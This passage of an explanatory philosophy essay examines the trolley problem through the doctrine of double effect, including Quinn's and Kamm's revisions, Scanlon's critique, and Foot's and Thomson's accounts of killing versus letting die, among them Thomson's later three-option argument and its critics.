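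Mangan's conditions permit the bystander to turn the trolley but do not require it. If the minimising rule still applies in full to side effects, it does require the bystander to turn the trolley. Anyone who thinks the bystander may choose either way must therefore weaken the minimising rule as well.

The driver can also obey the narrower rule, since he need not intend anyone's death whichever track he takes. People can always obey a ban on intentional killing by giving up any plan that requires a death.

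In the traditional Catholic version this ban is absolute, so saving any number of lives cannot justify killing an innocent person as a means. Secular versions can allow intended harm, but require a stronger justification for it than for harm caused as a side effect. The American philosopher Warren Quinn took this more moderate view when he restated the doctrine in 1989. He thought harm that comes from deliberately involving people in our plans needed a greater benefit to offset it than other harm did.

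The secular version replaces the single weight *w*, which could not fit the trolley verdicts, with two weights. Suppose that causing a death as a side effect is as bad as letting 2 people die, and causing one as a means is as bad as letting 100 die. Then the bystander may turn the trolley to save five people, or even two, but the surgeon may not cut up a visitor to save five, or even twenty, though he could do it to save a city. The absolute version in effect makes the second weight infinite. These numbers are invented and only reproduce the verdicts, so a defender of the doctrine still has to explain why intention should make a death weigh more.

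### Two bombers

Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with two wartime pilots. The terror bomber attacks a town to kill civilians, hoping that their deaths will break the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill civilians who live nearby. If both raids are certain to kill the same number of people and shorten the war equally, the minimising rule treats them alike. But if the residents had all left the night before, the tactical bomber would be relieved, while the terror bomber's raid would have failed. The doctrine forbids the terror raid and may permit the tactical one.

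Anscombe had real bombing in mind. As an undergraduate at the start of the Second World War, she criticised the British government for threatening to bomb German civilians if Germany bombed civilians first. In 1956 she opposed Oxford's honorary degree for Harry Truman, who had authorised the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. As Stuchlik recounts, she did not think it was murder to attack military targets as carefully as possible, even if this was sure to kill some innocent people, but she added that "unscrupulousness in considering the possibilities turns it into murder".

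### Common misreadings

Anscombe complained that non-Catholic thinkers denied the doctrine and Catholic thinkers abused it. The worst abuse is to treat a harm as permissible just because nobody intended it. Foot compares merchants who sell cooking oil they know to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who hand out the same oil to create work for themselves. Only the gravediggers intend anyone to die. Foot regards both groups as murderers, and a believer in double effect can agree, because earning a living is not a serious enough reason to poison people. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a doctor who treated kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine could not justify it by saying he only meant to relieve the pain.

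The doctrine also differs from the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, though people confuse the two. Someone can intend a death that he only allows. Foot imagines people who decide not to feed a starving beggar because medical researchers need bodies. The tram driver, by contrast, kills a man without intending his death.

The doctrine also does not forbid all intended harm. A surgeon who intentionally amputates a leg to save a patient's life does nothing wrong, and neither does a dentist who deliberately prods a sore tooth to find out where it hurts, though both may regret having to do it.

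### Does the doctrine really permit turning the trolley?

Some of the doctrine's strictest followers deny that it permits turning the trolley, though many people assume that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Anscombe among these absolutists. She preferred a more modest "principle of side effects", on which the ban on murder does not cover every unintended death. As Cavanaugh notes, she stressed that this principle "does not say when you may foreseeably cause death". It therefore does not settle the Bystander case.

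Another of Anscombe's examples suggests a reason to leave the switch alone. A man is stuck in the mouth of a cave while water rises behind him, and his companions will drown unless they get out. They could blow him up with dynamite, which would be intentional killing. Or they could open another exit by moving a large rock that would roll down and crush his head, in which case his death would be a side effect. Yet Anscombe proposed a principle on which moving the rock would still be murder, because the situation itself makes his death certain or very likely. The man on the side track is in much the same position, since he has steep banks on either side of him.

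Stuchlik objects that this principle would also condemn many attacks that followers of double effect have traditionally defended, since a bomb dropped on a military target is very likely to kill civilians who live beside it. He is more inclined to say that moving the rock is not murder. Cavanaugh takes Anscombe to accept some deaths that are certain but remote. A submarine's crew may close the flood doors on their shipmates, for example, because the men drown some time after the doors close. When the bystander throws the switch, the man's death is certain and follows within moments. Defending the bystander under Mangan's fourth condition therefore means arguing that saving five people is a serious enough reason to cause a certain and immediate death.

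## What are the main objections to the doctrine of double effect?

### The hospital gas

Foot described a hospital that can save five patients by manufacturing a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, whom nobody can move. His death would be a side effect, because it would do nothing to save the five. If saving five people is a serious enough reason for the bystander to cause a certain death as a side effect, it should be a serious enough reason for the hospital too, but it does not seem to be. Foot thought it would be wrong to make the gas, and presumed that the patient's relatives would win if they sued the hospital.

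The nature of the patients' illnesses does not seem to matter. Thomson changed the story so that all six are recovering, but the ceiling above five of them is about to fall. We can hold it up with a pump that gives off the fumes, and she thought it equally clear that we may not use it. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, uses trolleys instead of a hospital. Her agent can stop the runaway trolley with a bomb, but a piece of the bomb will kill a bystander. Or he can send a second trolley into the first, but it will run somebody over on the way. Kamm thinks both acts are wrong, although each saves five people and kills one as a side effect, just as turning the trolley does.

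Defenders of the doctrine can appeal to proportion. Otsuka (2008) points out in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem* that even the bystander must show that the harm is not out of proportion to the good. But all these cases weigh five deaths against one. If proportion only compares those numbers, Mangan's fourth condition must either permit the gas or forbid the switch.

The condition can cover more than numbers, as Domingo's version did. A modern list by Peter Cataldo, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the strength of the duty to prevent the harm. A hospital has a strong duty to protect its own patient, which may be why Foot's example seems so clear. The strength of the duty does not help with the bomb, which kills a stranger as surely and quickly as the trolley would.

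Kamm describes a version of the gas case in which she thinks we may spray the gas. The gas is harmless, but spraying it changes the air currents, which carry germs to a patient who then dies. So it may matter how directly we cause a death. But the trolley kills the man on the side track directly, and Kamm thinks we may turn it.

*Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* treats the doctrine as one part of the natural law tradition that goes back to Aristotle and Aquinas, and argues that critics misunderstand it when they take it out of that context. A defender could therefore rely on another part of the theory to rule out the hospital's use of the gas. The doctrine would still explain why George may not push the man off the bridge. But it would no longer explain on its own why the bystander may turn the trolley, because the bystander and the hospital both kill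 one person as a side effect of saving five.

### How close is too close?

The doctrine also needs a clear line between what someone intends and what he merely foresees. Foot used the story of the man stuck in the mouth of the cave to show how hard that line is to draw. Suppose his companions blow him up and then plead that they did not want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". Strictly speaking, his death is neither their end nor their means, because they only need him out of the way. Foot thought that followers of double effect would rightly reject this excuse, because the death is too close to what the companions were aiming at. But she expected them to have considerable difficulty saying what counts as too close.

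The same excuse is available in the trolley cases, because neither George nor the surgeon needs anyone to die. George needs something heavy in front of the trolley and the surgeon needs organs, but both would be glad if the person they used survived.

Jonathan Bennett made a similar argument about the terror bomber. As Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) explain in *Quinn on Double Effect*, the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they came back to life afterwards, his plan would have worked just as well.

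An obvious reply is that the bomber intends to kill the civilians, because he can make them seem dead only by killing them. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, shows why a follower of Aquinas cannot easily say this. Aquinas's followers hold that someone who can stop a murderous attacker only by firing a flame-thrower at him from close range may intend only to stop him, even though she knows he will die. But killing the attacker seems as closely connected to stopping him as killing the civilians is to making them seem dead. If that connection makes the bomber's killings intentional, it probably makes hers intentional too.

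### Quinn's repair

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) tried to do without closeness. He distinguished two kinds of harmful agency by asking whether the agent intends to involve the victim in a plan, rather than whether the agent intends the harm itself.

- **Direct agency:** The agent deliberately involves someone in something, in order to further his purpose by way of that involvement, and the victim comes to harm at least partly as a result.
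- **Indirect agency:** Either the agent intends nothing of this kind for the victim, or what he intends does not contribute to the harm.

Quinn's version of the doctrine is that, other things being equal, harmful direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency. The terror bomber may not need anyone to die, but he does need his bombs to hit the civilians, and this kills them. His agency is direct, as is that of George, who needs the trolley to hit the man, and the cavers, who need to blast their companion out of the hole. The bystander has no use for the man on the side track, so he harms that man only indirectly. Quinn thought direct agency was harder to justify because the agent offensively presumes that the victim is available for his purposes.

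As it stands, the definition covers too much. McMahan points out that summoning someone for jury service involves them in a plan and restricts their freedom, but isn't sinister. Quinn therefore applied his principle only to acts that would violate someone's rights whatever the agent intended. McMahan thinks this leaves out too much. In one of his examples, a man who wants to inherit his uncle's fortune asks him to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him. The chance is one in a million, but lightning kills the uncle. The request did not violate the uncle's rights, so Quinn's principle does not apply, even though the doctrine ought to condemn this sort of act.

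Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn still needs a notion of closeness. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary out in the library, so he gets Sam out of the way by lying to him about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the road. Jack has involved Sam in his plan and violated his right not to be deceived, and Sam has died as a result, but Jack is hardly comparable to a terror bomber. Quinn could answer that only Sam's absence from the library served Jack's purpose, and that the drive, not his absence, led to his death. But then the bomber can answer that only the *appearance* of death served his purpose, and that this appearance harmed nobody.

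Quinn could excuse Jack more simply by requiring the agent to foresee the harm. This would make no difference to the trolley cases, in which the agent knows who will die.

Shelly Kagan's grenade example raises a different difficulty. Defenders of double effect have long held that a soldier who throws himself on a live grenade does not commit suicide, because he intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. Kagan imagines someone else shoving the soldier onto the grenade. We would certainly say that this person intended the harm to the soldier as a means of saving the others. The soldier's body shields the others in the same way in both cases, so it is hard to see how the harm can be a side effect when he jumps. The soldier who jumps also acts directly by Quinn's definition, since he deliberately uses his own body to absorb the blast.

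Quinn can reply that direct agency is sometimes permissible. The soldier who jumps violates nobody's rights, whereas the man who shoves a comrade decides for him that he will die. This is a good reply, but it replaces the traditional explanation of the soldier's act with one based on consent. Self-defence, the case from which the doctrine began, raises a similar problem. A woman who uses lethal force to stop her attacker also acts directly, so something other than indirect agency has to justify her act.

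### The track that loops back

Thomson's Loop case is a problem for Quinn's version as well as the traditional one. It is like Bystander, except that the side track curves round and rejoins the main track on the far side of the five. The man on the side track is large enough to stop the trolley. Without him, the trolley would go round the loop and kill the five from the other direction.

In Loop, the bystander needs the man to be there, just as George does in Footbridge. Thomson reported that some people feel more uneasy about turning the trolley in Loop, but she thought the bystander was still permitted to turn it, because an extra bit of track cannot make a major moral difference.

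If she was right, the following claims cannot all be true.

1. The bystander may turn the trolley in Loop.
2. If he does, he intends the trolley to hit the man as a means of saving the five.
3. Nobody may intend harm to an innocent person as a means of saving others.

If someone would turn the trolley and admits that he would be using the man to stop it, he has to give up the simple ban on harming people as a means. He can then no longer use that ban to explain why George may not push.

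Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, notes that Quinn could accept some harmful direct agency as permissible, since he only requires a greater benefit to justify it. However, five lives are also at stake in Footbridge, so if saving five justifies using the man in Loop, it should also justify using the man on the bridge.

Kamm keeps the verdict in Loop by denying that the bystander intends the trolley to hit the man. Her doctrine of triple effect distinguishes between doing something *because* it will have an effect and doing it *in order to* produce that effect. In her example, we want to give a party for fun, but would not give it if we had to clean up alone. We give it because we know our friends will feel indebted and help, but not in order to make them feel indebted.

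In Loop, the trolley is heading for the five from the front, and Kamm thinks the bystander aims to remove this danger. Turning the trolley creates a new danger, since it could come back round the loop, but the man's body will stop it, just as the friends clean up the mess in Kamm's party case. On this view, the bystander turns the trolley because it will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

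Kamm supports this by asking what else the bystander would be prepared to do. Someone who intends a result will normally look for ways to produce it and try again if one fails. But if the trolley was about to jump over the man, the bystander need not be willing to give it an extra push to make it hit him. He could also turn the trolley and then try to pull the man clear, and if he succeeded, the five would be no worse off than before.

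Liao finds it implausible that anyone would aim only to stop the trolley from hitting the five *from the front*, since it would be just as lethal from behind. He also argues that we can intend things without passing Kamm's tests. Suppose a guest at a party asks an enemy to pass the nuts, not knowing that they contain something he is fatally allergic to. The enemy knows about the allergy and takes the opportunity to pass them. He clearly intends to kill the guest, even though he had not been looking for ways to do so and will not try again if the guest leaves the nuts alone.

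Liao doubts that Kamm's distinction would matter morally even if it applied. If we invite a rich friend to an expensive restaurant because we know he will insist on paying, we are taking advantage of him, even if our aim is to enjoy his company. The bystander likewise takes advantage of the man on the loop. Otsuka adds that turning the trolley does not lessen the threat to the five unless we count that it will hit the man. He concludes that Kamm has not separated Loop from Footbridge.

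Other followers of double effect reject Thomson's verdict. In *Two looping trolley scenarios*, Pruss (2023) thinks the answer depends on how the tracks join. In one version, if the five were not there, the trolley would continue along the main track without hurting anyone. Turning it then puts a man who was in no danger between the trolley and the five. Pruss considers this morally the same as pushing him in front of the trolley, since it should not matter which of the two we move. He therefore concludes that the bystander may not turn it.

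On Thomson's own track, if the bodies of the five did not stop the trolley, it would go round the loop, reach the one man from the other side and kill him, so all six people are in its path. Pruss compares this to a narrow tunnel in which five small people happen to be standing in front of a large one as a trolley approaches. If we moved the large person to the front, only he would die. Pruss thinks the large person ought in justice to agree to this, because it is unfair for five people to die protecting him. Pruss also thinks that when we put someone in danger, a duty to agree can have much the same moral effect as actual agreement. On his view, then, the bystander may turn the trolley on this track.

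Pruss's argument relies on a narrow notion of intention, similar to the one in the cavers' excuse. He holds that the bystander intends only that the man's body absorb the trolley's energy, not that the man die. Pruss can still condemn the cavers if their companion has not agreed and has no duty to agree. In Foot's version where the companion's head is outside the cave, he would survive if the cavers left him alone.

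Refusing to turn the trolley in Loop is less strange than Thomson made it sound. With the extra bit of track, the five are saved only because the trolley hits the man. Her verdict is also open to doubt, since Otsuka mentions an online survey in which people split about evenly over a case like Loop.

### Can an intention make an act wrong?

McMahan writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* (2009) that until about forty years earlier, moral philosophers had generally agreed that a person's intentions can affect whether his act is permissible. Thomson and T. M. Scanlon are the best-known philosophers to deny this.

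Kamm illustrates their objection with a driver who turns the trolley away from the five only because he wants to kill his enemy on the other track. The driver does not satisfy Mangan's second condition. But turning the trolley still saves five people and kills one, and it seems permissible whatever his reason for doing it.

Thomson imagined a doctor whose dying patient has requested a fatal dose of morphine. In the passage Holton quotes, the doctor asks a hospital official whether injecting it is legally permissible, and she says she can't tell until she knows what the doctor would intend. Intention seems the wrong thing to ask about, because when people wonder whether they may do something, they think about the act and its consequences, not about their own state of mind.

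Scanlon suggests in *Intention and Permissibility* that defenders of double effect confuse using a moral principle to decide what to do with using it afterwards to judge how someone decided. Intentions matter to the later judgement. The driver who kills his enemy reasoned viciously, and we can blame him for that, but his action was permissible. A critic who takes this view can still condemn the terror bomber without appealing to his intentions, on the ground that his raid has no military target important enough to justify the deaths.

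FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that the objection misunderstands how intention enters into the doctrine, and he restates the doctrine using the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it. One way to apply this idea to the trolley cases is to ask whether *anyone* could save the five in a given way without using the one, a question that can be answered without introspection. Someone could do so by turning the trolley at the switch, so turning it is permissible even for a person who hates the man on the side track. Nobody could do so by pushing the man off the bridge, which makes pushing wrong however good George's motives are.

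The drawback is that intention now matters less than many followers of the doctrine want. If a terror bomber and a tactical bomber would drop identical bombs on the same factory, either both may do it or neither may.

McMahan's storm case is harder for the critics to answer. Two men each ask an uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows. One hopes that lightning will kill his uncle, while the other only wants the windows closed and ignores the tiny risk. The risk and the result are the same, but McMahan thinks the difference in intention completely changes the morality of what they do. Scanlon could say that both requests are permissible and that the first man is simply much worse than the second. But it sounds odd to say that someone may try to get his uncle killed as long as the chance of success is small.

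Scanlon also objects that a follower of double effect would have to tell a badly motivated person not to do something he ought to do. For example, if the driver is required to steer away from the five, it would be perverse to tell him not to steer because he hates the one. Cavanaugh (2014), in *Double-effect Reasoning Defended*, denies that the doctrine has this consequence. A natural answer is that the driver should steer to save the five. He may not be able to stop hating the man, but he can adopt a plan that does not require the man's death, and so leave him alone if he jumps clear.

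Wołk (2025), in *Thomas M. Scanlon's Critique of the Doctrine of Double Effect*, also finds weaknesses in Scanlon's case against the doctrine. But he thinks Scanlon offers a workable alternative, which is to ask separately whether an act is permissible, what it means and whether the agent is to blame.

### Do people judge the act before the intention?

Under the doctrine, whether an act is wrong depends partly on what the agent intends. This would be circular if we decided what he intends partly by whether the act is wrong. The philosopher Gilbert Harman pointed out in 1976 that people tend to do this, and Joshua Knobe later confirmed it in experiments. In the best-known one, a company chairman starts a new programme to make money and does not care how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, most participants said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it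 helped, most said he had not helped it intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trolley heading for a rare wildflower, which somebody saves by turning the trolley onto a track where it kills a workman. Many of us would be inclined to say that he intended to kill the workman, but that a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people merely foresees a death. Yet the death is no more useful for saving the flower than for saving the five. If we describe the two cases differently, it is probably because we disapprove of only one of them.

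A defender can answer that the doctrine does not depend on how people ordinarily use the word "intend". In both cases, the plan would still have worked if the workman had leapt clear, so both deaths are side effects. The man who saves the flower still acts wrongly, because a flower is not a serious enough reason to cause a death.

This works well when the strict test gives an acceptable answer. But in the cave case the test implies that the cavers did not intend to kill their companion, and people who say the cavers "really" did may be relying on their disapproval of what the cavers did. The Knobe effect also weakens one argument for the doctrine, which is that wrongful harms are so often intended. If we tend to call a harm intended when we think it wrong, that pattern is not surprising.

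### One principle or several exceptions?

The philosopher Alison McIntyre has questioned whether the doctrine is a single principle. Someone who starts from an absolute ban on causing death will soon want exceptions for self-defence, risky operations, soldiers who throw themselves on grenades, and perhaps diverting the trolley. If they narrow the ban to *intentional* killing, they can try to allow all of these by calling each death a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this history may explain why the doctrine looks like one principle with many applications.

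A parent who throws a child out of a burning building intends to expose the child to a dangerous fall, because that is the only way to save the child from the fire. The parent's justification is that the fall is less dangerous than the fire. A surgeon can justify a risky operation in a similar way, and can add that the patient agreed to it. Neither justification applies to the bystander, who exposes a man to a trolley that was not going to hit him and has not asked his permission.

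Defenders may say that harm is unintended if the agent pursues a good end and regrets the harm, as in all these cases. But someone who kills an enemy he suspects of plotting against him could also say that he only wanted to be safe and regrets the killing, and the doctrine is supposed to condemn killings of this kind.

Mangan's fourth condition does not supply the missing justification, since it only requires a proportionately serious reason. McIntyre and other critics argue that once we spell out that reason in each case, it provides the whole justification. If they are right, anyone who defends turning the trolley has to say what justifies causing that particular death, not just that it is a side effect.

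## Is the difference one between killing and letting die?

Foot herself explained the trolley verdicts by the distinction between what we do and what we allow to happen, rather than by what anyone intends. She suspected that the doctrine of double effect owed its appeal to this distinction. On her account, the judge may not frame an innocent man, because he would be injuring one person to help others, but the driver may steer towards the one man, because he will injure somebody whichever way he steers.

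### Injury and aid

Foot uses "allowing" to mean forbearing to prevent. An agent allows something in this sense when it is already under way and the agent could step in but doesn't. For example, a person who sees someone walking towards a trap and keeps quiet allows him to walk into it. Foot sets aside another sense of the word, in which we allow something by removing an obstacle, as when we pull out a plug and allow water to flow.

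A person can do harm by omitting to act, so omitting is not the same as allowing. An actor who fails to turn up for a performance spoils the play himself and does not merely let it go badly. This matters for a trolley driver who freezes at the controls. In a passage that Kamm quotes, Thomson compares him with a motorist whose brakes fail and who simply takes his hands off the wheel. The motorist runs down the five people in front of him, and he can't plausibly say that he only let them die. Allowing harm also differs from causing unintended harm, since we can let someone die because we want him dead.

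Letting someone die can be as bad as killing them. A man who starves his child to death is as much a murderer as one who uses poison. But Foot thought that our duty not to interfere with people is usually stronger than our duty to help them. She wrote that there is surely something wrong with us for letting people starve in India and Africa, but that it would be nonsense to treat this as equally bad as sending them poisoned food.

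She therefore distinguishes negative duties (not to injure) from positive duties (to give aid). She took the terms from the jurist John Salmond but extended "positive duty" to include acts of charity that we may not strictly owe anyone. Negative duties are generally stricter. Even a parent, whose duty to feed his children is as strict as a positive duty can be, may not commit murder to get them food.

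| Case | What the agent weighs | Foot's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Injuring five against injuring one | Steer towards the one |
| Scarce drug | Helping five against helping one | Treat the five |
| Judge | Helping five against injuring one | Do not frame him |
| Serum | Helping several against injuring one | Do not kill him |
| A tyrant will torture five people unless we torture one | Helping five against injuring one | We may refuse |

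When the duties on both sides are of the same kind, the minimising rule applies. When an agent can help some people only by injuring others, the harm-avoidance rule normally comes first. This ranking avoids the contradiction between the two rules and forbids making the hospital gas, which double effect had trouble ruling out. Foot left open whether we may injure one person when the good at stake is great enough, and claimed only that the size of the evil need not always be our guide.

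Foot's example of the starving beggar fits the scheme badly. The people who want his body for research only let him die, yet Foot supposed that most of us would see this as a breach of a negative duty. If so, the distinction between negative and positive duties does not always match the one between doing and allowing, and it again depends partly on intention.

### Thomson's two theses

Thomson restated this solution in 1985 as two claims:

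- **Thesis I:** Killing one is worse than letting five die.
- **Thesis II:** Killing five is worse than killing one.

Judith Thomson's Thesis I, that killing one is worse than letting five die, explains why the surgeon may not operate. Her Thesis II, that killing five is worse than killing one, explains why the driver may steer away from the five. She offered Bystander as a counterexample to Thesis I, which would forbid the bystander to throw the switch even though doing so seems permissible.

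Thomson granted that the driver and the bystander are in different positions. The trolley company has made the driver responsible for the safety of his passengers and of anyone in his way, while the bystander is a private person who happens to be there. But she thought anyone who sees a trolley, a boulder or an avalanche heading for five people may deflect it onto one. She concluded that "kill" and "let die" were too blunt to solve the problem.

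A different version of Transplant challenges Thesis II. Suppose the five patients need organs because the surgeon, overworked last autumn, carelessly gave them a chemical that causes lung failure in some people and kidney or heart failure in others. If they die, he will have killed them, so he seems to have to choose between killing five people and killing one. Thomson then supposes instead that he poisoned them on purpose because they had named him in their wills, and now repents. She thought it plain that he still may not cut up the young man.

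This is possible because some killings take time. Between the poisoning and the deaths, the surgeon has a chance to save his victims, and if he does not take it, his killing of them includes letting them die. Thomson kept Thesis II as a claim about which act is worse, but denied that this settles what the surgeon may do now. If he does not operate, it will later be true that he murdered five people for money, which is worse than killing one person in a misguided attempt to save the five.

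A narrower version of the thesis avoids the problem. It applies when a person must choose between two acts available now, one that will kill five people and another that will kill one. The driver faces that choice, but the surgeon has already given the poison and can now only kill the young man or let the five die.

Thomson argued that the present tense matters because an agent has to ask which of the alternatives now open to him he may choose. Operating would save five lives, as it would for any surgeon. Its only other effect would be to improve this surgeon's moral record, and he may not kill someone for that. She thought the same was true when different people would do the killing. If a villain will kill five unless we kill one, his killing five would be worse than our killing one, but it does not follow that we may kill the one.

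Kamm applies this to a driver who has fallen off his trolley and landed beside a switch. He set the trolley moving, so if it hits the five he will have killed them. But at the moment of choice he can only kill one person or let five die, like the poisoner. Foot's theory would forbid him to throw the switch, though Kamm thinks he may. We could amend the theory so that a person may kill one to avoid becoming the killer of five, but the amendment would also allow the poisoner to operate.

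### Thomson changes her mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson decided she had been wrong about the bystander. Mahon recounts that Alex Friedman, one of Thomson's graduate students, had argued that none of the proposed solutions to the trolley problem worked, including hers. Friedman concluded that they failed because the bystander may not turn the trolley. If Friedman is right, nobody has to explain why the bystander may turn it when George may not push the man off the footbridge, and the bystander case is no longer a counterexample to Foot's solution.

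Thomson supported this conclusion with a new case in which the bystander's switch goes two ways. He can do nothing and let the five die, turn the trolley to the right and kill a workman, or turn it to the left, where he is standing, and die himself.

1. If the bystander can save the five by killing himself, he may not save them by killing the workman instead.
2. He does not have to kill himself.
3. So if he is unwilling to die, he must let the five die.
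4. Taking away the option of killing himself does not make it permissible to kill the workman.
5. So in the original case, Bystander, he may not turn the trolley.

Step 1 rests on the idea that anyone who wants to do a good deed should make the sacrifice himself if he can. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *The Trolley Non-Problem?* (2012), a blog post that endorses the argument, quotes her comparison with a man who wants to give money to Oxfam. He could send his own but doesn't feel like it, so he steals someone else's. The bystander who kills the workman does something much worse, because he takes a life rather than money.

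For step 4, Thomson considered two kinds of bystander. The first would not have turned the trolley onto himself even if he could. She thought he could not decently regard himself as entitled to force on the workman a sacrifice he would refuse to make himself. The second would gladly have died for the five. But the workman may not be willing to do the same and does not have to be, so the bystander has no right to sacrifice the workman's life.

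### May he kill the workman when he could kill himself?

Not everyone finds the verdict in step 1 obvious. In 1996 Peter Unger used a similar case to argue the reverse, that a bystander may turn the trolley onto someone else but should be ready to turn it onto himself. Di Nucci reports in *Self-Sacrifice and the Trolley Problem* that Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser presented the three-option case in an online test. Asked what a man called Jesse should do, 43% said he should kill the other person, 38% said he should sacrifice himself, and about 19% said he should do nothing. The answers were similar when the question was about "you" instead of Jesse.

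Shaver (2011), in *Thomson's Trolley Switch*, argues that the bystander should at least take the second-best option. Plausibly, turning the trolley onto himself is best, turning it onto the workman is next, and doing nothing is worst. If he is morally excused from the best act, it seems odd that he must then choose the worst. He may kill the workman instead because he is too scared to die. That may reflect badly on him, but Shaver thinks that letting five people die would reflect worse. Thomson could reject this ranking, since it assumes that killing the workman is better than doing nothing. She could also repeat her point about the poisoner, that we can't work out what a person may do from knowing which act is worse.

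William FitzPatrick objected in 2009 to the comparison with theft. According to Shaver, he argued that we cannot learn from such cases what we may do when someone bears the cost as a side effect of our diverting a threat. FitzPatrick also thought that we could respect the workman as our moral equal and still turn the trolley onto him. Shaver replies for Thomson that step 1 depends only on our agreeing that the bystander may not kill the workman in this case, and not on the comparison or a theory of equal respect. That is fair, but it gives Thomson little to say to the 43% who do not agree.

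Kamm thinks that Thomson took her steps in the wrong order. Suppose a bystander could save five drowning people by throwing them his spare life preserver, but he refuses and throws them another man's spare one instead, against that man's will. His behaviour is shabby, but throwing it isn't wrong, because both men had a duty to give up something so trivial to save five lives. So the fact that we could have borne a loss ourselves isn't enough to show that it is wrong to impose it on someone else. We first need to know whether anyone had a duty to bear it.

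Few opponents of consequentialism would dispute step 2, and Kamm accepts it. Thomson even thought that a person willing to die as soon as he learned that his death would save five others had a serious moral defect. A strict follower of the minimising rule has to reject the step, because for him killing himself and killing the workman are equally good, and he must do one or the other.

### From three options to two

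Losing an option can change what a person may do. In one of Kamm's examples, we can stop a murder by shooting the murderer in the leg or by killing him. We may kill him only if we can't shoot him in the leg. Thomson's case is different because the bystander could permissibly refuse the missing option. Kamm says that even an option he would never take might affect the others, because someone who has to choose between himself and another person might owe that person equal treatment, and might not owe it when his own life is not one of the options. She doesn't think this happens in the three-option case, but someone who accepts Thomson's verdict there could use the argument to avoid Thomson's conclusion about Bystander.

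Shaver attacks the reasoning about the unwilling bystander. Suppose I could save five people by letting my toenail go black, but I am so selfish that I would refuse. I cannot then decently think myself entitled to blacken a stranger's toenail to save them. But if that is the only way to save them, I am allowed, and even required, to do it. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft when he was young may have no business sending others to war, but whether he may bring back the draft depends on whether the country needs it, not on his having dodged it.

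Both examples show that a person with a bad character can do something right. It would be odd for Thomson to deny this, because she rejected the doctrine of double effect partly on the ground that an agent's state of mind does not determine whether his act is permissible. It would also be strange for permission to depend on the bystander's willingness to die because, as Shaver points out, a coward at the switch could then look for someone braver and ask her to throw it.

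Thomson could reply that nobody has to die for five strangers, whereas everyone has to put up with a black toenail. Shaver considers a principle that would make this difference matter. I may make someone else suffer a harm if I would have had a duty to suffer it myself, but not if suffering it would have gone beyond my duty. This principle permits blackening the stranger's toenail and forbids killing the workman, whether or not the bystander would be willing to die. Shaver is less sure of the principle than of the common verdict on Bystander, and he doesn't see why it should be true. Morality's letting me give special weight to my own life might explain why I don't have to die, but it doesn't explain why I may not turn the trolley onto someone else.

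The principle is also too broad, as another of Kamm's cases shows. I may keep a life preserver I need, even though five people will drown without it. But if I have one I don't need, I may give it to the five and not to a sixth person who will drown. I then let the sixth person die to save the five, though I was not required to die for them myself. To avoid condemning this, Thomson would have to limit the principle to killing. She believed that killing is worse than letting die, but the three-option case was supposed to help us see this in Bystander, and now her argument from that case depends on this belief.

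The argument about the willing bystander depends on the fact that the workman has not agreed to die. Shaver finds this disappointing, because it makes the third option irrelevant. People who approve of turning the trolley already knew that the workman had not agreed, and they evidently think that the deaths of five people are worse.

Kamm adds that we may sometimes impose losses that nobody has a duty to volunteer for. A government may draft people who had no duty to enlist, and a witness may give evidence that convicts a man who had no duty to testify against himself. In a case closer to the trolley problem, she thinks we may shield the five even if we know that the trolley will bounce off the shield and kill someone else. She thinks so even though that person hasn't agreed and we would not put up the shield if the trolley would bounce towards us. Thomson's supporters will probably reply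 that shielding people differs from steering a trolley into someone, but then lack of consent alone does not make the bystander's act wrong.

In December 2011, Di Nucci surveyed 152 people online to test whether the three-option case changes people's minds about the original one. Of those who answered the original case first, 67% said they should flip the switch, compared with 39% of those who had just answered the three-option case. A third group first saw a version with a stranger on each side track, and 56% of them said they would flip the switch in the original case. Di Nucci took this as support for Thomson. However, the third group had only 32 people, so chance could explain why its figure was higher than 39%. People may also have changed their answers because they had just imagined being on the track, which does not make their new answers more reliable.

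In *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, Graham (2017) agrees with the critics that Thomson's later view is mistaken, though he finds it illuminating. He proposes his own solution rather than returning to Foot's.

### What the driver may not do

Thomson still thought the driver must turn his trolley, even though the workman on the other track has not agreed either. If the driver doesn't turn it, he kills five people unjustly, while a bystander who does nothing treats nobody unjustly. Mahon explains the difference with an example from Thomson's earlier work. If two brothers are given a box of chocolates together and the elder keeps it all, he is unjust to the younger. If the box was given to the elder alone, keeping it all is mean but not unjust, because his brother has no right to the chocolates. Likewise, the five have a right not to be killed by the driver, but no right to the bystander's help.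 Thomson thought that if the driver could turn the trolley onto himself, he would have to do that.

Kamm replies that there is a limit to what the driver may do. Suppose he cannot steer, but can press a button that drops a heavy man off a footbridge in front of the trolley. He will kill five people if he does not press it, and one if he does. Even the narrower form of Thesis II implies that he should press it because, as in Driver, any weight we give to killing favours the one death over the five. Kamm thinks he may neither drop the man nor set off a bomb that would stop the trolley but kill someone nearby.

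The driver would certainly have to press the button if it dropped a rock and hurt nobody, even though, as Kamm notes, dropping rocks is not part of his job. So the limits of his job, which is to drive the trolley as well as possible, don't explain why dropping a person off a bridge would be different.

Kamm's verdict on the button is plausible, and it undermines Foot's solution whether or not the bystander may turn the trolley. The distinction between killing and letting die cannot explain why the driver may steer into one man but may not drop another in front of the trolley, because in both cases his only alternative is to kill five.

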